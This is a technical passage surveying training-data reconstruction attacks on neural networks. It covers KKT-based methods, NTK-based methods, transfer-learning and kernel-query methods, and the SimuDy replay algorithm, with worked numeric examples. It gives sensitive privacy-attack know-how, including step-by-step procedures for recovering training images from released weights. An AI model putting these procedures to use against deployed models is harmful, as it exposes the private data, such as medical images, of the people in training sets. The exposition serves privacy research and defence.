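| Complementary slackness | $\lambda_i = 0$ if $y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \neq 1$ | Only examples with a $q$ of exactly 1 count at all |

Stationarity is the equation the attacker needs. It contains only the final weights, the training examples and the unknown $\lambda_i$.

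A linear classifier with two weights shows how the conditions work. Its output is $w \cdot x$, so its gradient is the example $x$ itself. The training set has $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ with label 1, and $(-1, 1)$ with label $-1$. The shortest weight vector that satisfies the constraints is $w = (1, 0)$. The examples $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ both have $q = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, since $0.5 \cdot (1, 1) - 0.5 \cdot (-1, 1) = (1, 0)$. The example $(3, 2)$ has $q = 3$, so its $\lambda$ is 0. Replacing it with $(4, -1)$ would give the same weights, so no attack that uses only the final weights could distinguish the two training sets.

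Examples with a $q$ of exactly 1 lie on the margin, and they are the only ones this method could recover. Even these can't be uniquely determined from the weights in this example, because a training set with the single example $(1, 0)$, label 1 and $\lambda = 1$ gives the same weights. Accidental matches of this kind should be harder to find in a nonlinear network with many weights, where each example's gradient has many entries that depend on the example in a complicated way.

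### Turning stationarity into an attack

Haim and colleagues search for examples that satisfy the stationarity equation. They begin with $m$ dummy examples made of random noise, each with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and adjust all of them to minimise

$$\alpha_1\Big\| \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\|^2 + \alpha_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(-\lambda_i, 0) + \alpha_3\, L_{\text{prior}}$$

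The first part measures how far the dummy examples are from reproducing the weights. The second penalises negative $\lambda_i$. The third is the prior, which for images penalises pixel values outside the allowed range. The coefficients $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ balance the parts and were 1, 5 and 1 in the image experiments. The search resembles gradient inversion, except that the attacker tries to match the weights instead of a gradient and has to find the $\lambda_i$ as well as the data.

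The attacker doesn't know how many training examples there were or how many had each label. Haim and colleagues therefore make an upper estimate of the training set's size, use at least twice that many dummy examples, and assign each label to half of them. Each label then has at least as many dummy examples as the whole training set has examples, which is enough for any mix of labels. Extra dummy examples do no harm, because they can have a $\lambda$ of zero or duplicate a real example and share its $\lambda$.

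The loss leaves out the two conditions that assume a margin of 1, because a real network has some other margin, which the attacker doesn't know. Stationarity doesn't depend on the size of the margin. If it holds at $\theta$, it also holds at $c\,\theta$ once every $\lambda_i$ is multiplied by $c^{2-L}$, so the weights only need to have the right direction.

ReLU causes a more practical difficulty. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and because the slope is constant on each side, it provides no information about which way the search should move a pixel. Haim and colleagues replace this slope with a smooth curve when computing the search's updates, but leave the network's outputs unchanged.

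### What the attack recovered

Haim and colleagues first tried the attack on 20 points placed around a circle with alternating labels. They trained a three-layer network with 1,000 units per layer on these points and started the search from 100 random points. The search recovered all 20 training points, with a little noise. Some of the 100 points ended up elsewhere, but most of these had small $\lambda_i$, so the attacker could discard them without seeing the training set. Model inversion on the same network found 7 of the 20.

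The main experiments used 500 images, either from CIFAR-10, labelled as animals or vehicles, or from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled as odd or even. The networks again had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Haim and colleagues trained them for a million full-batch epochs and drew the first layer's starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001, far smaller than usual. The networks classified every training image correctly, as well as 88.0% of new images on MNIST and 77.6% on CIFAR-10.

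The 45 best reconstructions from each network closely resemble real training images, apart from some noise. Haim and colleagues report recovering dozens of images but give no total. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) later found that, for a comparable CIFAR-10 network, 40 of the 500 training images (8%) had a reconstruction with an SSIM above 0.4. That is a lot for a method that starts from noise and uses only the weights, but it is hardly the "large portion" of the training set that Haim and colleagues describe.

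Their other experiments show how far the set-up can depart from the theory:

| Change to the set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| More training images (50 up to 1,000) | Reconstruction becomes harder |
| Usual starting weights in every layer, with 10 or 50 images | Poorer images, some still recognisably related to training images |
| 10,000 epochs, not a million | Very similar quality |
| Batches of 50 images, not the full batch | Still recovers images on the margin |
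| Biases in all hidden layers, so the network is not homogeneous | Still gives high-quality reconstructions |
| Convolutional layers | The search did not succeed |

In the MNIST test with 10,000 epochs, the network still mislabeled some training images. The theorem therefore seems to describe a tendency that appears well before its conditions hold, but it guarantees nothing at that stage. The slow growth of the weights is another reason for caution. Lyu and Li showed that the length of the weights grows in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/L}$, where $t$ is the training time and $L$ is the number of layers. With three layers, the weights grow only about 14% longer between 10,000 and a million steps, so the changes from training take a very long time to outweigh the starting weights.

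### Why the original attack is brittle

Loo, Hasani and colleagues tried to reproduce these results in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation* (2023), but could not get the attack to work reliably without careful tuning and the special starting weights. Beyond the best few images, they judged more than 70% of the reconstructions to be poor.

The tuning is a serious objection if the method is meant as an attack, because it relied on the training images, which a real attacker doesn't have. The search has four settings, including its step size and the scale of the initial noise. Haim and colleagues ran 100 searches, each with a different random combination of settings and each taking about 30 minutes of computing. When they used the training images to pick the best candidates, they were also picking the best settings. They used the training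 images again to make the final pictures, averaging all the candidates that were nearly as close to a given training image as the closest one, which tends to remove noise. They then computed the SSIM of the average.

Loo and colleagues also doubted that the networks had come close to a KKT point. When they ran the attack, the squared length of the weights was about 333 before training and 377 after. The random starting weights therefore still made up much of the final weights, and the stationarity equation has no term for them. Haim and colleagues had suggested that incomplete convergence might cause some of the noise in their images.

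This may also explain why it matters that the first layer starts with small weights. Its roughly three million starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, have a squared length of only about 0.03, so nearly all of the 333 must come from later layers. The first layer's final weights are almost entirely the result of training. As in the division trick from the previous section, each step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training images, which makes this layer the most direct record of them. Haim and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that small starting weights make the network approach the KKT direction faster.

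### Weight decay, more classes and other networks

Buzaglo and colleagues removed the need for special starting weights by attacking networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero, and developers often use it. At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss is close to zero:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi(\theta; x_i)}\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) + \gamma\,\theta \approx 0$$

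Moving the first term to the other side and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the weights as a weighted sum of gradients again. This derivation requires only that training has nearly stopped, so it doesn't need a homogeneous network, a particular loss or infinitely long training.

Weight decay also almost eliminates the influence of the starting weights. Each step multiplies the current weights by $1 - \eta\gamma$ before adding the new change. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.001$, a million steps shrink the contribution of the starting weights to about 0.005% of its original size, which answers the objection about convergence. For some values of $\gamma$, Buzaglo and colleagues recovered more images from networks with ordinary starting weights than they could without weight decay from networks with small starting weights in the first layer. They also recovered images from a network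 with a convolutional first layer of 32 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units.

Because the derivation works for any loss, the attack can also be used on networks trained to predict a number, for instance with the squared error. In those networks, the images with the highest loss were the easiest to recover. The same pattern appears in classification as the dependence on the margin, since the examples closest to the boundary between the classes have the highest loss.

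With more than two classes, the relevant quantity is the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest score for any other class. Extending the attack directly, with a separate $\lambda$ for every pair of an image and a wrong class, failed. The version that worked has one $\lambda$ per image and considers only the highest-scoring wrong class. From a ten-class CIFAR-10 network trained on 500 images, it recovered 101 of them with an SSIM above 0.4, compared with 40 from the two-class network. In a second comparison with 500 images, ten classes gave more than six times as many good reconstructions as two. A network with more classes has more boundaries between them, so more images lie close to one. But the ten-class network labelled only 32% of new images correctly, so it is unlikely that anyone would deploy it.

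The size of the training set remains the main obstacle. Buzaglo and colleagues varied the width of a two-class network and the number of training images. They recovered all the images from a network of modest width trained on ten, but at most 8% when they trained on 500, even with the widest network, which had 1,000 units per layer. They then trained a network with 10,000 units per layer on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Only a few dozen images reached an SSIM of 0.4, although most of the training set lay on or near the margin.

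That result suggests that a surplus of weights is not enough for reconstruction. The large network has about 132 million weights, and 5,000 images contain about 15 million pixel values, so there are more than eight equations for every unknown pixel value. The 500-image networks had fewer than three, yet the attack recovered a larger share of their images. Buzaglo and colleagues think that many more of the 5,000 images may be recoverable, in which case the search for them would be the limiting factor. All their networks were small by current standards, had no skip connections, and were trained without augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering images during training.

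Many developers also train with optimisers other than plain gradient descent, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the maximum-margin theory to Adam and to Muon, a newer optimiser, but allows other measures of the weights' length. The left side of the stationarity equation then becomes a vector calculated from the weights, rather than the weights themselves. An attack based on this theory would have to match that vector, and the loss that Haim and colleagues use does not.

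### Classifiers built on large pre-trained models

Developers with little data often use a form of transfer learning in which they keep a large public model's weights fixed and train a small classifier on its outputs. For each image, the public model produces an embedding of 768 numbers. This approach is attractive for medical data because a hundred images can be enough.

Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked classifiers of this kind. They trained each classifier, which had one hidden layer of 500 units, on embeddings of 100 photographs, either of food or of animals and plants. The embeddings came from four public image models (ViT, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP). Seven of the eight two-class classifiers labelled more than 95% of new images correctly and the other labelled 85% correctly, which made them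 far more useful than the classifiers in the earlier experiments.

The attack has two stages. The first applies the method of Haim and colleagues to the small classifier, but searches for embeddings instead of images. This leaves the attacker far fewer values to recover. The classifier has roughly 385,000 weights. 100 embeddings contain only 76,800 numbers, while the 100 photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels, contain about 15 million.

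The second stage turns each embedding into an image by searching for one whose embedding points in the same direction. Oz and colleagues generate this image with an untrained convolutional network, whose structure favours natural-looking images. This gave poor results for CLIP, so they used an existing image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input.

Many of the reconstructions clearly show the same subject as a particular training photograph, though they are not pixel-for-pixel copies. ViT and DINO gave the best reconstructions. Those from CLIP looked natural but sometimes shared little more than the class with the original. The generator is a strong prior, so part of the resemblance to the training photographs must come from it. The CLIP version also used the length of the real training embeddings, which an attacker would not have.

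Oz and colleagues also found a way to choose good reconstructions without the training set, which had been a weakness of the earlier work. Turning one embedding into a picture takes about half an hour, too long to do for tens of thousands of candidates. Good candidates tend to resemble each other, because many separate searches arrive at the same training example, while the failures are scattered. The attacker can therefore group similar candidates, average each of the largest groups and turn only the averages into pictures. In a test with 25,000 candidates, Oz and colleagues formed 1,000 groups and used the 45 largest. Grouping also reduces the tuning problem, since the attacker can pool the results from many settings without knowing which one worked.

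The attack also works without excessive training. On one DINO classifier, the number of good reconstructions rose quickly only for about the first 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new images kept improving until step 10,000. So a developer who stopped training as soon as the classifier was good would already have exposed the data.

Developers may be able to reduce the risk by training just one linear layer on the embeddings, as they often do. Oz and colleagues found that their method performs badly in this case, and they suspect the reason is the small number of weights. The earlier example with $w = (1, 0)$ suggests another reason, that a linear classifier's weights give only a weighted sum of the examples. The attack also does much worse without weight decay. Oz and colleagues did not test it on models made by retraining the whole public model.

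### How far the equations determine the examples

Refael and colleagues proved that false training sets can satisfy the same equations, but their proof leaves open whether some networks avoid the problem. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question for networks with one hidden layer that raise each unit's input to a fixed power. If the power is 1, the network is linear and the KKT conditions determine only the weighted sum of the examples. If it is 2, they determine only a weighted sum of two-dimensional tables of products, which many different sets of examples can produce. If it is 3 or higher, they determine the margin examples in almost all cases, for the same reason that a three-dimensional table let Wang, Lee and Lei separate the examples in a gradient.

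The theorem requires the examples to be linearly independent and to have the same length, and the hidden layer to be very wide. For the third power, the layer needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ units, where $d$ is the number of values per example. That is 4.7 million units for a CIFAR-10 image, while Haim and colleagues used 1,000 per layer in their experiments. Their networks also use ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem makes successful reconstruction less mysterious, but it doesn't explain the reconstructions achieved so far.

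Even when the equations have the right solution, the search may not find it. Shen and colleagues improved several existing attacks with a method called sample splitting. When the search stalls, the method replaces a dummy example with several copies that share its $\lambda$ and moves the copies apart in a direction that lowers the loss.

*On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) studies reconstruction from networks built to give the same output for an image and its mirror image or rotated versions. All these versions have the same gradient, so they give the same loss, and the search tended to drift towards their average, a blurred symmetric picture. Generating the dummy images with an untrained convolutional network, as Oz and colleagues do, gave much better results on MNIST.

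The stationarity equation is easier to use for membership inference than for reconstruction, because the attacker already has the images. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient for every image in a large pool and looks for the $\lambda_i$ that best reproduce the weights. Training images tend to get larger values than other images. For each CIFAR-10 image, the attack has to find only $\lambda_i$, while reconstruction also has to find 3,072 pixel values. The $\lambda_i$ enter the equation linearly, so the search can't get stuck at a false minimum. In tests on three image collections, the attack did better than existing methods when the attacker had only the weights and a pool containing the training set. Reconstruction from the same equation has so far worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand images, and mostly on simple networks.

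## Reconstruction from the change in weights, assuming simple dynamics

An attacker who has the starting weights $\theta_0$ can subtract them from the final weights $\theta_f$, and so doesn't need to assume, as Haim and colleagues did, that training has outweighed them. The difference, $\Delta\theta = \theta_f - \theta_0$, is the sum of all the training steps.

Besides fine-tuned public models, the attack can be used in federated learning, where clients receive new weights at intervals and can subtract one version from the next. An attacker can also use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. But Loo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attack does not work if a developer trains a network from scratch and never releases its starting weights.

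### How many steps can act like one

The attacker still doesn't know the intermediate weights, but in the linear regime this doesn't matter. There, the network's output changes in proportion to the change in its weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The network is then linear in its weights but not in its input, since the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$ can be nonlinear in $x$. If the gradient were linear in $x$, we could recover only a weighted sum of the examples from the weights, as with a linear classifier.

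Take a network with a single output and the squared loss. At step $t$, each example in the batch adds its current error times its output gradient to the weights, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$. In the linear regime the gradient is the same at every step and only the error changes, so the steps add up to

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \eta \sum_t \big(y_i - f_{\theta_t}(x_i)\big)$$

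Suppose a network has two weights and trains on one example. The output starts at 0, the correct answer is 1, the output's gradient is $(1, 2)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The first step adds $(0.1, 0.2)$ to the weights, which raises the output by 0.5. Each step halves the error, so each step is half as long as the one before. The steps sum to $(0.2, 0.4)$, which is 0.2 times the gradient. A single step with a learning rate of 0.2 would have ended at the same weights.

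Tian and colleagues point out that reconstruction then reduces to gradient inversion for a single step. But the batch is the entire training set, and the attacker has to find the $\lambda_i$ as well as the examples.

### The neural tangent kernel

Very wide networks approach the linear regime. The theory behind this uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For two inputs, it is the product of their output gradients:

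$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

The kernel measures how much a training step on $x'$ moves the output for $x$. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly for the output to change a lot, so the gradients barely change and the kernel stays almost constant. In the limit of infinite width, it is exactly constant. Training to zero squared loss then gives $\lambda = K^{-1}(y - f_{\theta_0})$, where $K$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. In the example above, $K$ is the single number $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and $\lambda = 1/5 = 0.2$, as before.

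Researchers also call this lazy training, because the network's internal representations barely change during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts it with feature learning, in which the representations adapt to the task, and describes practical networks as often far from the lazy limit.

### The attack and its guarantee at infinite width

Loo and colleagues search for dummy images $\hat{x}_j$ and numbers $\lambda_j$ that minimise

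$$\Big\|\Delta\theta - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \lambda_j\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\hat{x}_j)\Big\|^2$$

This is the same search that Haim and colleagues used, but with $\Delta\theta$ in place of $\theta$, and $\lambda_j$ can be negative because an error can have either sign. The network doesn't have to be homogeneous, start from unusually small weights or train for a very long time. The attacker can compute the gradients at either the starting or the final weights. The choice makes no difference in the linear regime, but in practice Loo and colleagues got slightly better results with the final weights.

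They proved that if this loss reaches zero for an infinitely wide network, the dummy images include the entire training set. The theorem assumes that all the images have the same length when treated as vectors, though the attack also worked on images that didn't meet this condition.

The proof depends on what $\Delta\theta$ does to the network's output. At any input $z$, training changes the output by

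$$\Delta\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(z) = \sum_i \lambda_i K(x_i, z)$$

If the loss is zero, the dummy images and their $\lambda_j$ produce the same change as the training images at every possible $z$. At infinite width the NTK is universal, so two different weighted collections of points can't produce the same function, and the dummy images and their weights must match the training images and theirs. The one exception is a training image with $\lambda_i = 0$, which could be missed, but this happens only if the other images predict its label exactly, which has probability zero.

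The theorem applies only if the search succeeds completely. It also can't be used directly as an attack, because with infinitely many weights the attacker could calculate the loss only from kernel values that involve the training images they are trying to reconstruct.

### Results at realistic widths

For finite networks, Loo and colleagues used the same digit and CIFAR-10 tasks as Haim and colleagues. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units on 20 to 500 images. They used twice as many dummy images as training images and kept the same search settings throughout.

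At a width of 4,096, the best reconstructions looked the same as the originals apart from slight noise. Smaller training sets were easier to recover, and each width had a fairly sharp limit. With 200 digits and a width of 1,024, quality collapsed after about the 80th image. That network has about 1.9 million weights, and the digits have 157,000 pixel values, so having twelve times as many weights as pixel values was not enough to recover all the digits.

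Drift from the linear regime explains part of this failure. Loo and colleagues also trained a linearised version of each network, in which the gradients can't change, and recovered more images at the same width. For the ordinary networks, they measured how much the table of kernel values changed in shape between the start and end of training. Reconstruction error correlated strongly with this change, which was smaller for wider networks and smaller training sets. The change was also smaller with ten classes than with two, and the ten-class reconstructions were better.

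Stopping training early generally improved the attack, even when the network had not yet fitted its labels well. The kernel has drifted less by then, and Loo and colleagues suspect that the images also contribute more equally early on. Early stopping, which developers use to avoid overfitting, therefore does not protect against this attack.

Results against the original attack were more mixed. At a width of about 1,000, the new attack did much better on the first 50 digits, but both did poorly after that. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the two best results of Haim and colleagues, though they had used the training images to help choose the settings for those results. Loo and colleagues beat those results only with wider or linearised networks.

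They also attacked a realistic case, a public ResNet-18 fine-tuned on a few images per class. They recovered some images of birds and everyday objects, but the quality was limited. To do this, they used 64-bit arithmetic, kept the batch normalisation statistics fixed, and gave each dummy image two coefficients, one for its gradient at the starting weights and one for its gradient at the final weights. Higher-resolution images and deeper convolutional networks were also harder to attack.

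### Why outliers come back first

The images that the network is slowest to fit are the most exposed. $\lambda_i$ adds up an example's error over the whole of training, so these images get a large $\lambda_i$ and make up more of $\Delta\theta$. In the two-weight example, the error halved at each step and $\lambda$ came to 0.2. If the error had fallen by only a tenth at each step, $\lambda$ would have been 1. An image with a small $\lambda_i$ changes the weights so little that the search can treat its contribution as noise.

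Loo and colleagues confirmed that images with larger $\lambda_i$ were reconstructed with less error. These tend to be outliers, which are hard to predict from the rest of the data. Deleting them doesn't protect the remaining images. Starting with 900 CIFAR-10 images, Loo and colleagues repeatedly removed the 20 easiest to reconstruct and trained a new, smaller network on the rest. Each time, other images became easy to reconstruct. Carlini and colleagues had found the same pattern in membership inference and called it the privacy onion.

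### Too few dummy images

If the attacker uses fewer dummy images than there are training images, the search doesn't recover individual training images. When Loo and colleagues used 20 dummy images to attack a linearised network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, most of the results looked like averages of a class.

These averages can still be useful for training, even though none of them is a real training image. In dataset distillation, researchers make a small artificial data set that trains a network nearly as well as a much larger one. Loo and colleagues proved that, at infinite width, their loss is a variant of an existing distillation method's loss, with an added penalty that keeps the artificial images close to the real ones. On the digits, a new network trained on 20 reconstructed images reached 88% accuracy, against 93% with all 500 real images and 74% with 20 random ones. On CIFAR-10,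 the reconstructed images gave 72%, and random images gave 70%.

### How wide a network has to be

The infinite-width theorem doesn't specify how many weights are enough. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a model where the linear regime holds exactly. A random-features model has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the $p$ weights that combine the hidden units into an output. The gradient of the output with respect to those $p$ weights is the list of hidden-unit values, called the features of the input, and it doesn't depend on the weights being trained.

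Such a model can fit $n$ training labels once $p$ exceeds $n$. Iurada and colleagues argue that recovering the inputs requires $p$ to be well above $dn$, where $d$ is the number of values per input. They trained models on 100 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks, for which $dn$ is 307,200. The training error vanished at around 100 weights, but the reconstruction error dropped only at around 300,000. With ten times as many weights, they recovered all 100 images almost perfectly. A repeat run reconstructed some images as negatives, because an image's sign can't always be determined from the features of a ReLU network.

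Their proof is narrower than these experiments. It assumes that the attacker knows every weighted sum that the training examples' features can form, while a real attacker knows only one, the final weights. Under that assumption, every dummy example must be close to a training example. Iurada and colleagues proved that the dummy examples don't all copy the same training example, but only for training sets of two.

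Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, removed the unrealistic assumption. They proved that, with high probability, a search that minimises the loss exactly recovers an approximate copy of every training example if the random-features model is wide enough. If all the examples have similar $\lambda_i$, their bound on the required width grows with roughly the fourth power of $n$. For 100 CIFAR-10 images and a tanh activation, it exceeds $10^{16}$ units if the one constant they leave unspecified equals 1. The bound is probably very loose, since Iurada and colleagues succeeded with about three million units.

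The requirement falls if all the examples lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace of the input space, because $r$ then replaces $d$ in the bound. A set of 100 images spans at most 100 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 values in each image. If the trained network has a fully connected first layer, the attacker can find these dimensions from that layer's weights, because each training step changes those weights by weighted sums of the inputs. Tansley and colleagues restricted their search to these dimensions, which leaves 100 unknowns per image, and then used only the last layer's weights to find the images. This roughly halved the width needed on artificial data and gave reasonable results on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer network.

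These results apply to trained networks only if the last layer is very large. Iurada and colleagues recovered 100 CIFAR-10 images from an ordinary two-layer network with ten outputs, but its last layer had about 1.2 million weights, which implies roughly 123,000 hidden units. In their ResNet experiments, they could reconstruct ten images only when the last layer had more than 30,720 weights, or 3,072 per image. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 weights, too few for even two images at that rate. An attack on all the layers can use more weights, but it must also handle the drift in their gradients.

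Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering a whole training set is impossible when $p$ is far below $dn$, because the weights can't store that many bits. They add that individual outliers might still be recoverable.

### Reconstruction from answers alone

The proof by Loo and colleagues concerns the network's outputs, which raises the possibility of an attack that never uses the weights. Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, built one for kernel methods, an older family of models that includes support vector machines. A kernel method makes a prediction by comparing the new input with the training examples:

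$$f(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

Here $k$ is a fixed measure of similarity that the attacker knows. The attacker submits many inputs and records the numerical outputs. The search then adjusts dummy examples and their $\lambda_j$ until this formula gives the same outputs. The inputs need no labels, so any large collection of public images will do.

Barzilai and colleagues proved that, for many common kernels, a perfect match on more than $n(d+2)$ random queries reveals every training example. Here $d$ is the input dimension and $n$ is the number of dummy examples, which must be at least the size of the training set. For 500 CIFAR-10-sized images, that is about 1.5 million queries. They recovered recognisable faces from a model trained on 500 celebrity photographs. Attacks on CIFAR-10 models also worked with several kernels, including the NTK.

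Keeping the weights secret would therefore not protect the training data of a kernel method that returns precise scores. An infinitely wide network in the linear regime behaves like a kernel method, so the same should hold for it. Barzilai and colleagues say the connection to real networks is only approximate, and their experiments don't show that queries alone can reveal an ordinary network's training data.

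### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so it may stay closer to the linear regime than training from scratch. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experimental support for the linear approximation in pre-trained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, notes that earlier work had not measured how close the approximation is.

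An attacker can't adjust words gradually the way they can adjust pixels, so *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead selects real text from a public collection. The method looks for passages whose combined training steps would move the weights in the direction of $\Delta\theta$. Because gradients change direction during training, it also computes them at points on the straight line between the starting and final weights.

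Morris and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The method chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned model labelled. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. But the method did not recover the articles. The chosen text was hardly closer to them than random text was, with a distance of 1.07 against 1.11. *WARP* (2026) aims only to estimate, from the weights before and after fine-tuning, what share of the fine-tuning data came from each subject area.

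### Where the linear assumption fails

Tian and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They trained networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and used cosine similarity to compare the direction of each image's gradient in different epochs. A score of 1 means the direction never changed.

| Network | Units per hidden layer | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two layers | 200 | 0.913 |
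| Fully connected, two layers | 1,000 | 0.931 |
| Fully connected, two layers | 4,000 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-18 | – | 0.599 |

The fully connected networks became more linear as they got wider, as the theory predicts. A score of 0.599 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, so in ResNet-18 an image's gradient at one point in training poorly predicts its gradient at another. The measure is imperfect, since with several classes the gradient of the loss can change direction merely because the errors shift from one class to another. Still, the gap between the two architectures is large, and *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) also describes realistic models as usually outside the lazy regime.

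High alignment doesn't ensure good reconstruction either. Tian and colleagues ran the attack of Loo and colleagues on a fully connected network with 1,000 units per hidden layer, trained on 100 images, and got an average SSIM of only 0.14. On a ResNet trained on 50 images, they got 0.08. Even the version of the attack that combines gradients from the start and end of training leaves out the gradients in between, which can point in quite different directions in a ResNet. SimuDy estimates these intermediate gradients by replaying the training steps.

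## How simulated training recovers data

SimuDy stands for Simulation of training Dynamics. Each replay produces its own intermediate weights, which the attack uses in place of the real ones the attacker never sees.

### The algorithm

1. The attacker fills a set of dummy images with random noise, using as many images as the real training set has.
2. The attacker gives each dummy image a random label, with the same number of images in every class.
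3. The attacker divides the images at random into batches and keeps this division for the whole attack.
4. The attacker sets the network to the real starting weights $\theta_0$.
5. The attacker trains it on the dummy batches for all $T$ epochs. At each step, the attacker computes the batch's gradient at the current simulated weights, clips it if it is too long, and subtracts $\eta$ times the result. The run ends at simulated final weights $\hat\theta_f$.
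6. The attacker computes a loss that compares $\hat\theta_f$ with the real final weights $\theta_f$.
7. The attacker works out how this loss would change with each dummy pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and returns to step 4.

Every small change to the images therefore costs a full training run, and Tian and colleagues show images after as many as 30,000 changes. The loss in step 6 is

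$$L = 1 - \frac{\langle \theta_f - \theta_0,\; \hat\theta_f - \theta_0\rangle}{\|\theta_f - \theta_0\|\,\|\hat\theta_f - \theta_0\|} + \alpha\, \text{TV}(\hat x)$$

TV is the total variation of the dummy images, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes it. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) introduced this loss for gradient inversion, using a single gradient instead of the total change in the weights. Subtracting $\theta_0$ is essential in fine-tuning, where the weights move only a little. If the starting weights have length 100 and training moves them by 1, the final weights of any two runs point in almost the same direction, whatever the data.

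Random labels do no harm at the start because the dummy images are all noise. It doesn't matter which images are labelled "frog", as long as the right number are.

The simulation keeps its batches fixed, while the original training reshuffled the images every epoch. The attack works only if the grouping has little effect on the final weights. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier attack that also replays training, reports that most random divisions into batches gave similar weights at the end of an epoch.

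Gradient clipping is another departure. Noise images tend to produce much larger gradients than photographs, which could make the replay diverge in early rounds. As the dummy images become more natural, their gradients shrink and clipping should matter less.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and add a learned list of numbers, the position embedding, to each patch. Its gradient equals the gradient at the input of the attention layer, which the attacker can't see. Tian and colleagues therefore add a second cosine term for the position embedding alone, which helps put the patches in the right places.

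### An example with one weight

Suppose a network predicts $wx$, the correct answer is 1 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(wx-1)^2$. Training starts at $w = 0$ and takes two steps on the single example $x = 2$, with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for $w$ is $(wx-1)x$, so the first step moves $w$ to 0.2. This reduces the error from 1 to 0.6, so the second step adds only 0.12, and the final weight is 0.32.

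An attacker who assumes that the second step was the same as the first would solve $0.2x = 0.32$ and get $x = 1.6$. Leaving the size of the steps free, as Loo and colleagues do, gives $\lambda x = 0.32$, which some $\lambda$ satisfies for any $x$ except zero. Replaying both steps with $x$ unknown gives

$$w_1 = 0.1x, \qquad w_2 = w_1 - 0.1\,(w_1x - 1)\,x = 0.2x - 0.01x^3$$

Setting $w_2 = 0.32$ gives $x = 2$, the correct value. The attacker can also find it by search, starting at $x = 1$ and reducing half the squared gap between $w_2$ and 0.32. The slope of that loss is the gap multiplied by the rate at which $w_2$ changes with $x$, which is $0.2 - 0.03x^2$. Each update below subtracts 40 times the slope from $x$.

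| Guess for $x$ | Replayed final weight | Gap to 0.32 | Rate of change of $w_2$ | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.190 | −0.130 | 0.170 | 1.884 |
| 1.884 | 0.310 | −0.010 | 0.094 | 1.922 |
| 1.922 | 0.313 | −0.007 | 0.089 | 1.945 |
| 1.945 | 0.315 | −0.005 | 0.086 | 1.961 |

But the equation has two more solutions, at about 3.12 and −5.12. With $x = 3.12$, the first step almost reaches 0.32 and the second adds very little. With $x = -5.12$, the first step goes to −0.51 and the second goes to 0.32. A search that starts above about 2.58 and takes small steps will settle on 3.12, which is the wrong answer even though the loss there is zero.

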